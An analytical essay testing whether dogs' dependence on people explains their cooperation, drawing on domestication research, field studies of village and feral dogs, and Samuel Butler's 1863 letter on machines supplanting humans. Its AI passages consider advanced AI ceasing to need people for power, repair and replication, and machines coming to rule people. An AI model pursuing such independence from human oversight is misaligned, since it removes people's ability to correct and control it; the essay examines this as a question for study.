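# Mutual dependence in the dog–human partnership and in relations between people and advanced AI

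## The argument from dependence and its terms

Dogs have lived alongside people for at least 15,000 years or so. They herd, guard, hunt and keep company; people feed them, shelter them and often decide which of them breed. Since the nineteenth century, writers have used this partnership as a model of how people and machines might one day live together. The comparison can be comforting. If two species so unequal in power get on well, perhaps people and advanced artificial intelligence (AI systems that match or exceed people at most kinds of work) could too. The argument from dependence is a reply to that comfort, and it has three premises:

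1. Dogs cooperate with people because their survival and breeding depend on people.
2. Advanced AI will stop depending on people for computing power, maintenance and replication.
3. The incentive to cooperate that dependence supplied then ends.

Conclusion: the dog–human case gives no assurance about advanced AI.

This conclusion is modest. It gives up one reason for expecting good behaviour from advanced AI, but doesn't imply that AI would turn on people. Premise 3 is also modest, and close to true by definition, because removing a need removes any incentive that came from it. It becomes a much stronger claim if a reader assumes it means that no incentive is left.

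Premise 1 combines two claims, that dogs depend on people and that this dependence is why they cooperate. Someone could accept the first and deny the second, arguing that dogs cooperate because of a temperament they developed over thousands of years of living with people. In that case, the example of dogs might still be somewhat reassuring about AI, provided an AI could have a similar temperament. Premise 2 is a forecast about technology and industry, so facts about dogs have no bearing on it.

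A further complication, which Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, is that a line of AI systems could rely on people and still gain no advantage over its rivals by helping them.

### Mutualism and its baseline

Biologists classify relations between two species by the effect on each one's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) set out the usual scheme in *Evolving around humans*, the supplement to *A universally applicable definition for domestication*. A relation is mutualistic if both populations gain, commensal if one gains and the other is unaffected, and parasitic if one gains and the other loses.

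The natural way to judge whether a party "gains" is to compare it with the no-interaction baseline, which is how well that party would do if the two had never met. A mutualism is then a relation in which each party does better than that baseline.

It is hard to show that a given relation qualifies as a mutualism. Farming gave people more food, but as Lord and colleagues note, it also worsened their teeth and left them short of vitamins and minerals. Measles most likely began as a cattle virus, and it infected nearly every child until there was a vaccine. Nobody has properly weighed these gains and losses to establish whether people came out ahead of the baseline. Biologists also disagree about the early stages of domestication. *Domestication and Human/Wildlife Mutualism* (2024), a review by an ecologist at the University of Kansas, disagrees with biologists who class the first wolves around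 human camps as commensal, meaning that the wolves ate scraps and gave nothing back. The reviewer argues that the relation was a mutualism because those wolves cleared away rotting leftovers and gave warning of other predators. The evidence is partly Indigenous oral history and partly inference, so it is better for showing that a benefit was possible than for measuring one.

Fitness is also different from welfare. A species can count as benefiting from a relationship because its numbers have grown, even if its members live badly. By this biological measure, a large human population living poorly under the care of machines would be a success. Anyone who claims that people and AI are in a mutualism therefore has to define "better".

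### What counts as domestication

Specialists have never agreed on what domestication is. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines it as a kind of mutualism that lasts over many generations and in which one organism takes on significant influence over the other's reproduction and care. She distinguishes it from the management of a wild species and from agriculture.

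Lord and colleagues object to all definitions of domestication based on human control, because most populations that people call domestic are not under it. More than three quarters of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and large numbers of free-living cats, pigs, goats and donkeys thrive despite determined efforts to cull or sterilise them. They add that a definition requiring mutualism is hard to apply because mutualism is hard to prove.

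The first objection is weaker against Zeder than against some others because she writes of "influence". A village whose rubbish heap feeds a pack of dogs certainly influences the pack, even though nobody there picks the mates. For the typical village dog, it is debatable whether this amounts to *significant* influence over breeding.

Lord and colleagues propose persistence, rather than control, as the test of domestication. They call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside an environment that people have made. Any population living outside that environment is a sink population, in which deaths outnumber births. They accept the odd-looking results that horses are not domestic, because herds sustain themselves without people, and that the common bed bug probably is. Spengler and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, favour a broader definition.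 According to *Unravelling domestication* (2025), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, this definition includes every organism whose evolution humanity has significantly altered, from cats to body lice.

The persistence test is awkward for the argument about AI because it builds dependence into the meaning of "domestic". If the word means "unable to persist without people", then domestic animals depend on people by definition, but supporting half of premise 1 still requires showing that dogs are domestic in this sense. Zeder's sense separates lasting influence over care and breeding from need, so it is more useful for testing the premise.

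Zeder's definition also leaves open which party domesticates the other. Lord and colleagues limit domestication to nonhuman populations in human-made surroundings, so under their definition a machine cannot domesticate people. Biologists who use definitions closer to Zeder's already apply them to pairs that don't include humans. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* (2020) describes one such pair.

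### The withdrawal test

A party's dependence on its partner is how much it would lose if the partner stopped supplying what it supplies and the party had to find a substitute or do without. One can test for dependence by removing the partner, or imagining it gone, and seeing what the party loses.

A little notation shows how this differs from benefit. For either party, let *N* be its no-interaction baseline, *R* how well it does inside the relation, and *W* how well it does after the partner has gone and it has found what substitutes it can. Then:

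- benefit = *R* − *N*
- dependence = *R* − *W*

Benefit and dependence are equal only if *W* = *N*, meaning that losing the partner leaves a party where it would have been had the two never met. Often it leaves the party somewhere else. In an invented example, a population scores 10 on its own and 15 in partnership, but during the partnership it loses abilities it no longer uses and would now score 4 without the partner. Its benefit is 15 − 10 = 5, and its dependence is 15 − 4 = 11. Lord and colleagues give a real example of such a loss in the bacterial strains that ferment milk, which have lost genes they would need to ferment sugars from other sources.

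*W* can also end up above *N*, and this is the case that matters for AI. AI systems exist only because people built them, so their no-interaction baseline is zero and their benefit from people is as large as a benefit can be. We can't infer their dependence from this, because dependence concerns what they would lose in the future if people stopped helping them. In principle, that loss could fall to zero even for a system that owes its whole existence to people.

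Dependence is also separate from control. People ride horses, fence them and choose their mates, yet horse populations do not need people. Bed bugs probably cannot persist without human buildings, though nobody controls them. They are also parasites, so dependence does not imply that a relation is friendly.

Dependence is also not the same as liking, as the camp dingoes of Australia illustrate. Aboriginal Australians took pups from wild dens, raised them almost as if they were human, named them and gave them a place in the kinship system. The grown animals foraged for themselves and typically went back to the bush to mate. *Domestication and Human/Wildlife Mutualism* presents this as a close mutualism with an animal that did not need people to live or breed. This is a difficult case for the view that closeness requires dependence, although a defender of the argument could fairly reply that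 the dingoes were free to leave and most of them did.

A partner is obligate if it cannot persist without the other, and facultative if it benefits from the other but can persist alone. The persistence test of Lord and colleagues tests whether a partner is obligate, but *R* − *W* can be large for a facultative partner too. For example, a dog population that shrank by nine tenths without people and then held steady would be facultative, even though most of the dogs would be lost.

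An individual's survival does not guarantee its population's, or vice versa. A pet poodle left to live outdoors might starve within a month even if dogs as a whole would survive. Conversely, every animal in a sink population may live a reasonably long life while the population dies out, because too few young replace them.

The last distinction is between needing a partner to survive and needing it to breed. Lord and colleagues mention dogs with skeletons so deformed by breeders' choices that they rarely produce healthy pups without a vet. Such a dog can eat, run and sleep unaided, so a year-long withdrawal test would reveal few problems, but after thirty years there might be no dogs of that kind left.

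Whether one party depends on another can change with the setting. House cats seem unable to sustain themselves away from people in their original Eurasian range, but they live in remote desert in Australia, where they have no natural competitors.

### Two ways to cast the parts

In the numbered argument, the AI is compared to the dog because it depends on people to sustain it, and the worry is that this dependence will end. But the dog is also the weaker party, and if AI keeps improving, people may become the weaker party instead. So the roles can also be swapped, with the AI as the master and people as the dog.

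When people take the AI's place as the dog, the relevant question becomes why people behave well towards dogs, rather than why dogs behave well towards people. Premise 1 concerns only the dog's dependence, which doesn't protect the weaker party and, if anything, leaves it with less to bargain with. People would be protected if the AI needed something from them or cared how they fared. In the first case, the relation would be an exchange mutualism, which would hold even if neither party cared about the other. In the second, it would be a care mutualism, which holds only because the stronger party cares about the weaker.

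The same ambiguity arises with crops. Spengler and colleagues recall that the anthropologist David Rindos asked whether humans domesticated cereals or cereals domesticated humans. He answered that one might equally well say the plants chose people to protect and spread them. Both descriptions fit the same history, and two species can depend on each other at the same time, but to different degrees. "The dog–human case" therefore covers two cases, dogs' dependence on people and people's dependence on dogs, and anyone who draws comfort from it, or refuses to, should specify which they mean.

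### Butler's three needs

Samuel Butler, an Englishman running a sheep station in New Zealand and later a novelist, took the second reading in 1863. He had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June. In it he imagines that machines are evolving through selection for their usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection, and that they will end as the superior race. People will then be to the machines what "the horse and the dog are to man".

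Butler professes not to mind. He writes that people treat their domestic animals with great kindness, and that the machines will treat people kindly in turn because they will need people to feed them, repair them when they are sick, attend the birth of their young, and bury their dead or work them up into new machines. He also imagines what would happen if the needed party disappeared. If every animal in Great Britain except man died and all trade with other countries stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful; if mankind disappeared, the machines would be as badly off or worse.

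On this account, masters are kind to servants because they need them. This reverses the roles in premise 1, so it makes a different claim about dogs from the one in the modern argument. It would be supported by evidence that people are good to dogs because people need dogs, not by evidence that dogs need people.

The letter itself contains the weak point. Butler first remarks, in a parenthesis, that the birth of machines will always remain in human hands. A few sentences later he takes this back, saying that machines depend on people to continue their species only until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He thinks they may well develop them, since "man's interest lies in that direction" and machinery already helps to make machinery. This is premise 2, stated more than 160 years ago, with an explanation of how it would come about. People themselves will build the machines that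 end the dependence, because it is in their interest. The letter closes by calling for war to the death against every machine.

When Butler reworked the passage for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he distanced himself further from the hope of kindly treatment. The narrator translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that caused a revolution, after which a country gave up its machines. The treatise's author attributes the hope to other people. "Herein lies our danger," he writes, and complains that many seem ready to acquiesce in "so dishonourable a future". The claim itself is also weaker, since the machines' existence depends on people only "in a great measure" and the machines will rule with a rod of iron.

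He complains that the hope makes people passive while their own dependence grows. He reverses the withdrawal test and argues that if people lost every tool and garment, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, the race would be extinct in six weeks. Even the sudden loss of steam power, he says, would be like doubling the population without adding any food. In the notation above, *W* for people has fallen far below *N*, since their remote ancestors managed without any of these things. He considers the reply that machines exist only to serve human wants and die out when they fail to, and answers that the servant becomes the master by steps too small to notice. He also doubts that human moral influence would keep the machines in order, since he would never put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine".

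Butler also raised an objection to his own picture. In an 1865 piece, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he called it a mistake to "animalise" machines, which he saw as extra limbs of the human body. A railway train, for example, is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If that is right, there is no second party, and talk of mutualism or dependence between people and machines is confused. This view is surely right about a steam engine, but it holds for AI only as long as the systems neither pursue goals of their own nor compete in a way that makes some versions spread and others vanish. Lo and Zhao stress that such competition requires no intention to reproduce.

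Butler's three needs closely match those of modern AI. Feeding is now the supply of electric power, with the fuel and the grid behind it. Repair is the upkeep of chips, cooling systems and buildings. Birth is replication, which for AI, unlike a steam engine, divides into copying a model's files and manufacturing the chips that run the copies. Copying the files is easy. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can already reproduce itself with heritable variation, but describes Butler's vision, in the form of such models competing for computing power and energy, as "still far off". Making chips takes mines, factories and a great many people. Like a dog that cannot whelp without a vet, an AI that could copy itself but not make chips could carry on for a while after people withdrew, but it could not replace what wore out.

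## How far dogs depend on people to survive and breed

Applying the withdrawal test to dogs means imagining that people disappear and working out what the dogs would lose. The answer varies by need, since people can supply a dog's food without choosing its mate, and it also varies by dog.

### Who the world's dogs are

About a billion dogs are alive today, by the estimate in Aeon's *Who could dogs become without humans in their lives?*, an essay by Jessica Pierce, who writes on animal ethics. Most of them are not pets. Hansen Wheat and Wynne, in *The unfulfilled potential of dogs in studying behavioural evolution during the Anthropocene*, divide dogs into three groups by how they feed:

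- **Pets** live in people's homes and eat what their owners give them. They make up about 17–24% of all dogs.
- **Scavengers** live outside and eat food that people provide, mostly without meaning to. Some have names and owners, while others avoid all contact with people. This is the largest group.
- **Hunters** do not rely on human food. Nobody knows how many there are, though Hansen Wheat and Wynne take them to be fewer than the scavengers.

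Researchers group scavengers and hunters together as "free-ranging" dogs, which make up roughly 80% of all dogs. Most village and street dogs are scavengers.

Capellà Miternique and Gaunet (2020), in *Coexistence of Diversified Dog Socialities and Territorialities in the City of Concepción*, define a feral dog as one that lives wild, avoids people, and gets no food or shelter that anyone *intended* it to have. A dog that feeds at a rubbish dump at night and runs from people is therefore feral, even if it lives entirely on human food. Feral dogs are also a small minority. In Italy, a 1981 census found about 800,000 free-roaming dogs, and Boitani, Francisci and Ciucci (2016), in *The ecology and behaviour of feral dogs*, put the feral share at about a tenth.

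Dogs also move between these groups. Owners abandon pets, families take in strays, and some scavengers join hunters. It is harder for hunters to move back toward people, because a dog that has not met people early in life does not easily learn to live close to them. The groups can also live side by side. Capellà Miternique and Gaunet counted 103 dogs in one square kilometre of Concepción, Chile, and sorted them into eight kinds by how the dogs lived with people.

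### Food

*Anthropogenic Food Subsidy to a Commensal Carnivore* (Butler, Brown and du Toit, 2018) describes an 18-month study, in 1995 and 1996, of what free-ranging dogs ate in a farming district in Zimbabwe. All 236 dogs in the district had owners, and all roamed freely. The researchers examined 945 droppings from 72 dogs. Because droppings can't show whether a dog killed an animal or found it dead, they also followed 16 adult dogs for 486 hours, by day and by night, and estimated the weight of every meal.

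By weight, 88% of the dogs' food came from people, including maize porridge, crops, dead livestock and human faeces. Faeces made up about a fifth of the diet. Most households had no latrine, and the faeces had more than twice the protein of the porridge. But people deliberately provided only 13% of the diet, and the dogs found the rest themselves. The researchers never saw any of the 16 dogs kill anything except insects. Most of the adult dogs were in good condition.

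These dogs relied heavily on people living nearby but very little on being fed by them. If every owner in the district had stopped feeding them but kept farming, the dogs would have lost about an eighth of their food. They would have lost most of it if the farmers had left, though perhaps not at once, since the livestock would have taken a while to die out.

Studies elsewhere also find dogs gathering where people leave food. De Melo, da Silva and colleagues (2023) photographed 554 free-roaming dogs in a Brazilian city over a year and mapped where they found them (*The Influence of Community Feeders and Commercial Food Outlets*). The dogs clustered near households that put out food and near shops and restaurants. This evidence is weaker than the Zimbabwean study's, because householders may put out food where dogs already gather.

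In *Genetic inference of the mating system of free-ranging domestic dogs*, Natoli, Bonanni and colleagues (2021) studied packs on the edge of Rome that kept well away from people. The dogs fed daily on meat that volunteers left by the road each morning, and there was more than they ate. Their behaviour towards people was therefore a poor guide to how much they depended on them. Natoli and colleagues note that rural dogs often eat wild prey as well, but that populations independent of human food are rare.

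A diet study measures what dogs eat while human food is available, so it provides evidence about *R*, how well dogs do with people around, but not about *W*, how well they would do after people had gone. Dogs that can scavenge carcasses have little reason to hunt. In India, free-ranging dogs live mainly on scraps, but Paul and Bhadra (2018), in *The great Indian joint families of free-ranging dogs*, report that they can form large packs and bring down goats and deer. The 88% figure is therefore good evidence that dogs would have to change how they live if people left, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't.

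### Mating

Hansen Wheat and Wynne estimate that about 90% of dogs breed outside human control. They base this on a study in the United States, which found that people controlled only half of dog matings. If the same is true of pets throughout the developed world, and pets are 20% of all dogs, then people control 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of matings.

The calculation applies one American study to every pet dog in the developed world. It also assumes that pets mate as often as other dogs, which neutering alone makes doubtful. But the broad conclusion holds without the exact figure, because about four fifths of all dogs are free-ranging and nobody chooses their mates for them.

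Hansen Wheat and Wynne also say that this 90% are subject only to natural selection, which is too strong if it means that people have no effect on which dogs breed. When Natoli and colleagues began sampling the Roman dogs, people had already neutered a quarter of those whose sex was known. In West Bengal, people take away more male pups than female ones. People aren't choosing mating pairs in either case, but they are changing which dogs are left to mate.

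Human food may also affect how dogs mate. A wolf pack usually has one breeding pair, and the father and older offspring help feed the pups. Natoli and colleagues used DNA from 44 of the Roman dogs, including 17 unborn pups, to reconstruct a family tree, and found that both males and females had offspring with several partners. They propose that a mother with plentiful food nearby needs less help, which removes much of the reason to stay with one mate. They didn't vary the food supply to see whether mating changed, so this is an inference from comparing dogs with wolves. If they are right, the dogs' mating system depends on food from people even though the dogs choose their own mates.

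### Raising pups

For dogs to breed successfully, someone has to feed, guard and warm the pups for months. Among free-ranging dogs, other dogs do most of this work. Paul and Bhadra watched 23 litters in West Bengal and found that in 19 of them an adult other than the mother helped. After a car killed one mother the day after she gave birth, the pups' grandmother looked after them until she died in their tenth week. Males cared for the pups in 14 litters, mostly by playing with them and protecting them. On average, males spent about 12% of the time observed on active care, and mothers about 20%. Paul and Bhadra call these levels comparable, but with so few litters their statistical test could easily have missed a real difference.

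People mainly provide food that keeps the mother in milk, and places to shelter. They also kill a great many pups. The best figures on both come from another census in West Bengal, *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues, 2016). Between 2010 and 2015 the team worked in seven study areas of one to two square kilometres each. An observer walked every road and lane two or three times a day, noted each new litter, and later recognised the pups by their coat colours and patches. The team followed 95 litters, with 364 pups, to the end of the seventh month, by which age dogs can start to breed. When a pup died or vanished, they recorded the cause from what they had seen or what local people told them.

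Only about 19% of the pups (69) were still there at seven months. The team linked 63% of the losses to people and 32% to natural causes such as disease, and had no reliable record for the other 5%. People caused hardly any losses in the first month, when the pups were in their dens, but became the main cause after that.

"Linked to people" covers cars, poison and beatings, but also pups that people, mostly children, took away. Some of these became pets, but as far as the team could tell, most ended up abandoned and starved. The researchers counted every pup taken as dead unless it came back, because it had left the breeding population. They also counted missing older juveniles as lost, though many had probably moved on, as young dogs do. So the true survival rate was likely somewhat above 19%, and the 63% is not a count of killings. The team chose the sites partly for convenience, so the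 figures may not hold for village dogs in general.

A population can survive losses on this scale. The 95 litters left about 0.7 survivors each, and roughly 60% of the survivors were female, or about 0.44 daughters of breeding age per litter. At that rate, a mother needs a little over two litters to replace herself. If she breeds once a year, she has to live about three years to have a third litter. Many dogs don't live that long. In the Zimbabwean district, 61% of the dogs were a year old or younger and only 11% were over three. Butler and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of human food keeps females fertile year-round, which makes up for the deaths, but they call this hypothesis untested.

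The 63% doesn't show that dogs would do better without people. Without people, there would be no cars or poison, but the food they provide would go too, and some of the pups that a car would have killed would starve or fall ill instead. The census also suggests that living near people can help pups survive. In urban areas half the pups were gone by 95 days, while in the suburbs, where fewer people live, half were gone by 71 days. Paul and colleagues think that the cities offered more food and shelter and that people there interfered less with the dogs. The two kinds of area could differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether people save more pups than they kill.

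### Populations that manage alone

A few dog populations seem able to sustain themselves away from human-made surroundings. Natoli and colleagues give three examples of dogs that have lived for a long time without relying on people for food or to maintain their numbers: the dingoes of Australia, the wild dogs of the New Guinea highlands, and a population on Isabela Island in the Galápagos.

If dingoes are dogs, as Natoli and colleagues count them, then dogs as a species are not obligate partners of people, because dingoes would survive even if millions of street dogs died out. Someone who thinks dingoes have been separate for too long to count as dogs would have to rely more on the other two populations. All three populations live where there are no wolves. As with the house cats of the Australian desert, they may survive without people because they lack natural competitors. Dogs' survival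 on an island without wolves may be a poor guide to whether they could survive alone in Europe or most of Asia.

Evidence from Italy, however, suggests that even feral dogs depend on people. Luigi Boitani and his colleagues chose a group of dogs in the Apennines, about 100 kilometres east of Rome, because it seemed truly feral. Nobody deliberately fed or sheltered these dogs, and they consistently avoided people. An earlier paper, *Comparative Social Ecology of Feral Dogs and Wolves* (Boitani and Ciucci, 1995), drew on a three-year project in the Abruzzo region and other published work. It concluded that feral dogs are "not reproductively self-sustaining" because too many of their young die. The dogs keep up their numbers by taking in recruits, and they depend on people indirectly for those recruits as well as for food and space.

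In the terms of the previous section, this is a sink population, in which newcomers make up the shortfall. Such a pack of wild-living dogs would last only as long as there were other dogs nearby to join it, though an observer who found it in the same valley every year might well think it was independent.

Boitani and Ciucci call for studies in other habitats and over several generations, and for a closer look at whether the breeds in a group's ancestry make a difference. They attribute much of what feral dogs do to "evolutionary inertia" left over from domestication, because these animals had escaped the pressure of natural selection. That explanation allows a more hopeful forecast than the finding itself. If newcomers keep joining from the villages, a feral group may never have the chance to adapt to the wild. Without the villages, the group would get no recruits and could die out, but any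 dogs that did breed successfully would pass on the traits that helped them. Nobody has observed this happening in a mainland population.

### A world without people

*A Dog's World* (2021), by Jessica Pierce and Marc Bekoff, an ecologist who studies animal behaviour, is the fullest attempt to imagine how dogs would fare if people vanished.

*Would Dogs Be Better Off Without Us?* (2022), an extract, predicts hardship for dogs left without people. Dogs shut in houses, shelters and laboratories would die where they were. Many others have never had to find food or shelter and would fail at it. Where dogs are crowded together, they would compete for scarce resources. Neutered dogs might live for years but would leave no descendants. The extract predicts far fewer dogs in the end, but presents this as no great loss because careless pet-keeping and intensive breeding have pushed numbers too high.

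They still think enough dogs would survive for populations to take hold, for four reasons. Most of the world's dogs already live outside anyone's home, so they have practice in looking after themselves. Dogs eat almost anything, from berries and insects to small mammals, so they could find substitutes for scraps. They can still hunt, find mates, raise young and live in groups. And once people stopped choosing which dogs breed, natural selection would favour those best suited to the new conditions. The answer in Pierce's essay is "almost certainly yes", provided that the climate crisis has left the planet habitable.

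Friederike Range, who studies dogs and wolves at the University of Veterinary Medicine Vienna, similarly told Live Science, for *Could dogs survive without humans?*, that food would be the main problem for dogs without people, and that dogs who could find it would be perfectly happy without human company. She also regards the difference between wolves as hunters and dogs as scavengers as one of degree, since wolves sometimes scavenge and dogs sometimes hunt.

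There are several reasons to doubt this optimism. The first step in the argument treats living without a home as if it were living without human support. Most dogs have no home, but nearly all of them live on human food, as Pierce herself says, and that food would disappear. The Zimbabwean dogs looked after themselves very capably but killed almost nothing. The Italian dogs lived more like wild animals than the great majority of free-ranging dogs do, yet by Boitani and Ciucci's account even they couldn't maintain their numbers. We also don't know how many dogs already hunt and could start a new population. Even David Barash, who praised the book in the Wall Street Journal, called it an "untestable" thought experiment.

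Live Science's article predicts that dogs would interbreed with wolves wherever their ranges overlapped, as already happens in Italy. After enough generations, the animals in a European forest might have plenty of dog ancestry without being a population of dogs. Whether dogs had survived there would then depend partly on how one defines a dog.

Even so, the claim that some dogs would survive is modest, and the size of the dog population makes it much more likely to be true. If 99.99% of a billion dogs died, 100,000 would remain. Dogs live in almost every habitat that people do, so the species would die out only if every population failed, including the few that already survive without people. Pierce and Bekoff are probably right that the species would survive. Their case is weaker for any particular population of village dogs, where the Italian findings should count for more than a list of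 things dogs can still do.

### What is left of premise 1

The claim in premise 1 that dogs depend on people to survive and breed needs to be more exact. Most dog populations depend on human food. Without it they would shrink sharply, and some would disappear. Few need people's permission to breed. The exceptions are mostly pets, especially breeds that can rarely produce healthy pups without a vet. The species as a whole is probably facultative, meaning that it gains enormously from living around people, at least in numbers, but could persist without them.

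A facultative partner can still depend heavily, so a version of premise 1 that speaks of loss rather than extinction passes the test.

The other half of the premise, that dogs cooperate because of this need, is harder to defend. People can use a dog's need for food as leverage only if they can withhold food when the dog behaves badly. An owner can withhold a pet's dinner, but a Zimbabwean farmer could withhold only about an eighth of what the village dogs ate. The dogs found the rest in the fields and around the houses, whether or not they had been useful.

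## Whether dependence explains why dogs cooperate

Village dogs that find most of their own food have little to fear from a withheld meal, so fear of losing food can't be the main reason dogs get on with people. Dependence could have worked more slowly, by affecting which dogs left pups, even if no dog knew that it needed people.

A dog cooperates with people when it acts in ways that benefit them, such as barking at a thief. A dog that sleeps by the road and bites nobody only tolerates them. An explanation of why dogs are tame may therefore not explain why they cooperate.

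### How need could have shaped dogs

The causal story has five steps:

1. People held things that wild canids (members of the dog family, such as wolves) could use, including meat, warmth and safety from other predators.
2. Some canids were calmer or more useful around people than others, partly because of their genes.
3. People tolerated or favoured those animals, and drove off or killed others.
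4. The favoured animals ate better and raised more pups.
5. The pups inherited the traits that people had favoured, so those traits spread.

Dependence matters at step 4, because favour makes no difference to an animal that eats just as well elsewhere. But step 3 matters as much. Suppose that human food is enough to raise two extra pups a year, and that a friendly canid and a wary one compete for it. If each gets half, each raises one extra pup, and friendliness gains nothing, however much both need the food. If the friendly one gets three quarters, it raises 1.5 extra pups and the wary one 0.5, a lead of one pup. With the same split but only a fifth as much benefit from the food, the lead would shrink to 0.2. The pressure towards friendliness is the product of how much the food matters and how unevenly people share it, so there is no pressure if either is zero.

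Step 5 can happen fast. *Chasing the Tale* (Weimer and Vining, 2024) discusses breeding experiments that quickly made captive foxes more cooperative with people. But the experimenters deliberately chose the parents, and nobody knows whether Ice Age hunters did anything similar.

### Which came first

Dogs were genetically distinct from wolves by at least 15,800 years ago, according to recent ancient-DNA research summarised in the sled-dog review *Living Technology*. The two lineages may have split between 20,000 and 40,000 years ago. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* reports that the earliest widely accepted dog bones come from Spain, Germany and Switzerland and are about 17,000 to 14,000 years old. The first people to live with dogs were therefore hunter-gatherers who moved from camp to camp, rather than farmers. Neither bones nor genomes directly record how the animals behaved,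 and there are four competing accounts of that behaviour.

One account is that wolves tamed themselves by scavenging what people left around their camps. The less fearful and less aggressive wolves could feed closer to people, so they ate more, bred more and gradually became a separate population. The computer simulation in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* supports the idea that wolves could have become dogs quickly without anyone breeding them, though a simulation can show only that this was possible.

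The review *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* calls the scavenger account untenable. It argues that during the coldest part of the last ice age, human groups were too small, scattered and mobile to leave enough waste for a population of wolves. Many hunting peoples also had ritual rules against wasting an animal's remains, and wolves that had lost their fear of people without growing up among them would have been dangerous to live near. A defender could reply that large kills sometimes left people with more meat than they could guard, as Weimer and Vining note, but that supply seems too irregular to sustain a population. If the scavenger account is right anyway, wolves depended on people's leftovers before they did anything useful for people.

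Hunter-gatherers in many places have taken young wild animals as pets. On one account, Ice Age people did the same with wolf pups, perhaps when the pups were eight to ten days old. Most of these wolves would have gone back to the wild as adults, but a few of the friendliest would have stayed and bred. Weimer and Vining mention archaeological evidence that early people cared for a very sick young dog, which had almost no chance of surviving without them. This fits a relationship that began with affection rather than use. But it can't show how the relationship began, because dogs already existed by then.

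A pup that young depends on its carers for everything, while the wolf population it came from doesn't depend on people at all. In this account, then, individual animals depended on people before they cooperated with them, but the population became dependent later. Australia's camp dingoes are the best living parallel, but most of them left to breed in the bush. This is a problem for the account, because raising pups produces a tame lineage only if enough of the tamed animals stay to breed.

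In Scientific American's *What Is a Dog Anyway?*, the palaeoanthropologist Pat Shipman suggests that wolves found, tracked and surrounded prey, and people then killed it from a distance with weapons. Both sides would have gained from the start. She cites fieldwork by Karen Lupo and Jeremy Koster showing that people who hunt with dogs get more meat per hour than those who hunt without them, even though the dogs eat some of it.

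That is good evidence about modern dogs, but weaker evidence about the period before about 15,000 years ago. According to *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs*, people in that period hunted in ways that left little tracking or retrieving for a wolf to do. *Living Technology* also notes a long gap between the first dogs and the first evidence of specialised working dogs. This would mean that cooperation began between two species that could each already hunt, before they depended on each other.

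**Inherited sociability.** Wolves lived in packs long before they met people, so the temperament that makes dogs good company may be older than the partnership. *The founder sociality hypothesis* adds this idea to the scavenger account, proposing that the social behaviour that helped early wolves settle near people and find mates drove the first stages of their taming. On this view, the disposition to cooperate came before dependence. The closest evidence comes from the fox experiments, which show that friendliness towards people can be partly inherited, but not how friendly Ice Age wolves were.

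Only the scavenger account clearly puts a population's dependence before its cooperation, and it faces serious objections. The accounts can be combined, since people might have taken pups from wolves that already loitered around their camps. So nobody can safely claim that dogs *began* to cooperate because they needed people. Dependence is a more plausible explanation for cooperation later in dogs' history. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs* finds strong evidence that people have selected dogs over the last 15,000 years, so the five steps could have acted mostly on animals that were already dogs.

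### Living off people without helping them

Dependence alone does not produce cooperation. House mice and rats in towns live in people's buildings and eat people's food, and most of them would starve without it. They have lived this way for thousands of years, spoiling grain and spreading disease without helping people in return.

Mice could help a household by eating less of its grain and fouling less of what they leave, even though they can't guard a house or find a deer. Lack of ability alone therefore doesn't explain why they don't help. They also lack the incentive, because the household can't tell which mouse held back, so the grain that one mouse spares goes to the others. This is why such restraint hasn't spread.

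Pet and laboratory mice belong to the same species as wild house mice, and both groups live on human food. Pet and laboratory mice are far calmer around people because breeders have chosen which of them would have young, so their behaviour affects whether they breed.

Dogs themselves provide a closer test. The packs on the edge of Rome avoided people even though they lived on meat that volunteers provided. Any dog that came could eat it, so a friendly dog got no more than a shy one.

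### Helping people without needing them

The greater honeyguide, a small African bird, leads people to wild bees' nests. It calls to a honey-hunter, flies ahead from tree to tree, and goes quiet when it arrives. The hunter smokes the bees, opens the nest with an axe and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Honeyguides get very little wax without people, but wax only supplements their diet of insects, as *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* notes. If people withdrew, the birds would lose a prized food but would probably survive.

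Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Guides and cheats*, studied honeyguides with Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique. Any bird that turns up can eat the wax, so a honeyguide can let another bird do the guiding and eat afterwards, and many do. The researchers recorded 180 encounters with 91 birds they could recognise. The bird was guiding in only 69 of those encounters, and just over half the birds never guided.

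To find out why any bird guides, the researchers identified the guide on 23 hunts, then trapped the birds that came to the wax and recorded their order of arrival. The guide came first at nine sites, or 39%, compared with the 5.6% expected by chance. The first bird gets the pale, pure wax that honeyguides like best.

The 5.6% figure holds only if every honeyguide in earshot of the hunters, about 24 on average, was competing for the wax. If only four were competing, the guide would have come first a quarter of the time by chance, and nine times out of 23 would be weak evidence. Whatever the exact figure, the likely explanation is that a bird that has just led someone to a nest is already there when the nest is opened.

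The available evidence does not support the common belief that honeyguides also punish hunters who leave no wax, by leading them to a lion or a snake. Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, report that four of 108 guided hunts in 2018 ended at an animal other than bees: three at snakes and one at a dead galago, a small primate. Such hunts were no more common where people had recently left birds without wax, but the comparison involved only those four hunts and seven ordinary ones. The researchers think that the birds misremembered where they were going. Stronger evidence against punishment is that hunters in parts of Africa deliberately withhold wax to keep the birds hungry, and the birds go on guiding.

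The partnership can also continue when people don't need the honey. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers for *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* and found that honey-hunting there is mainly a pastime for boys who herd cattle.

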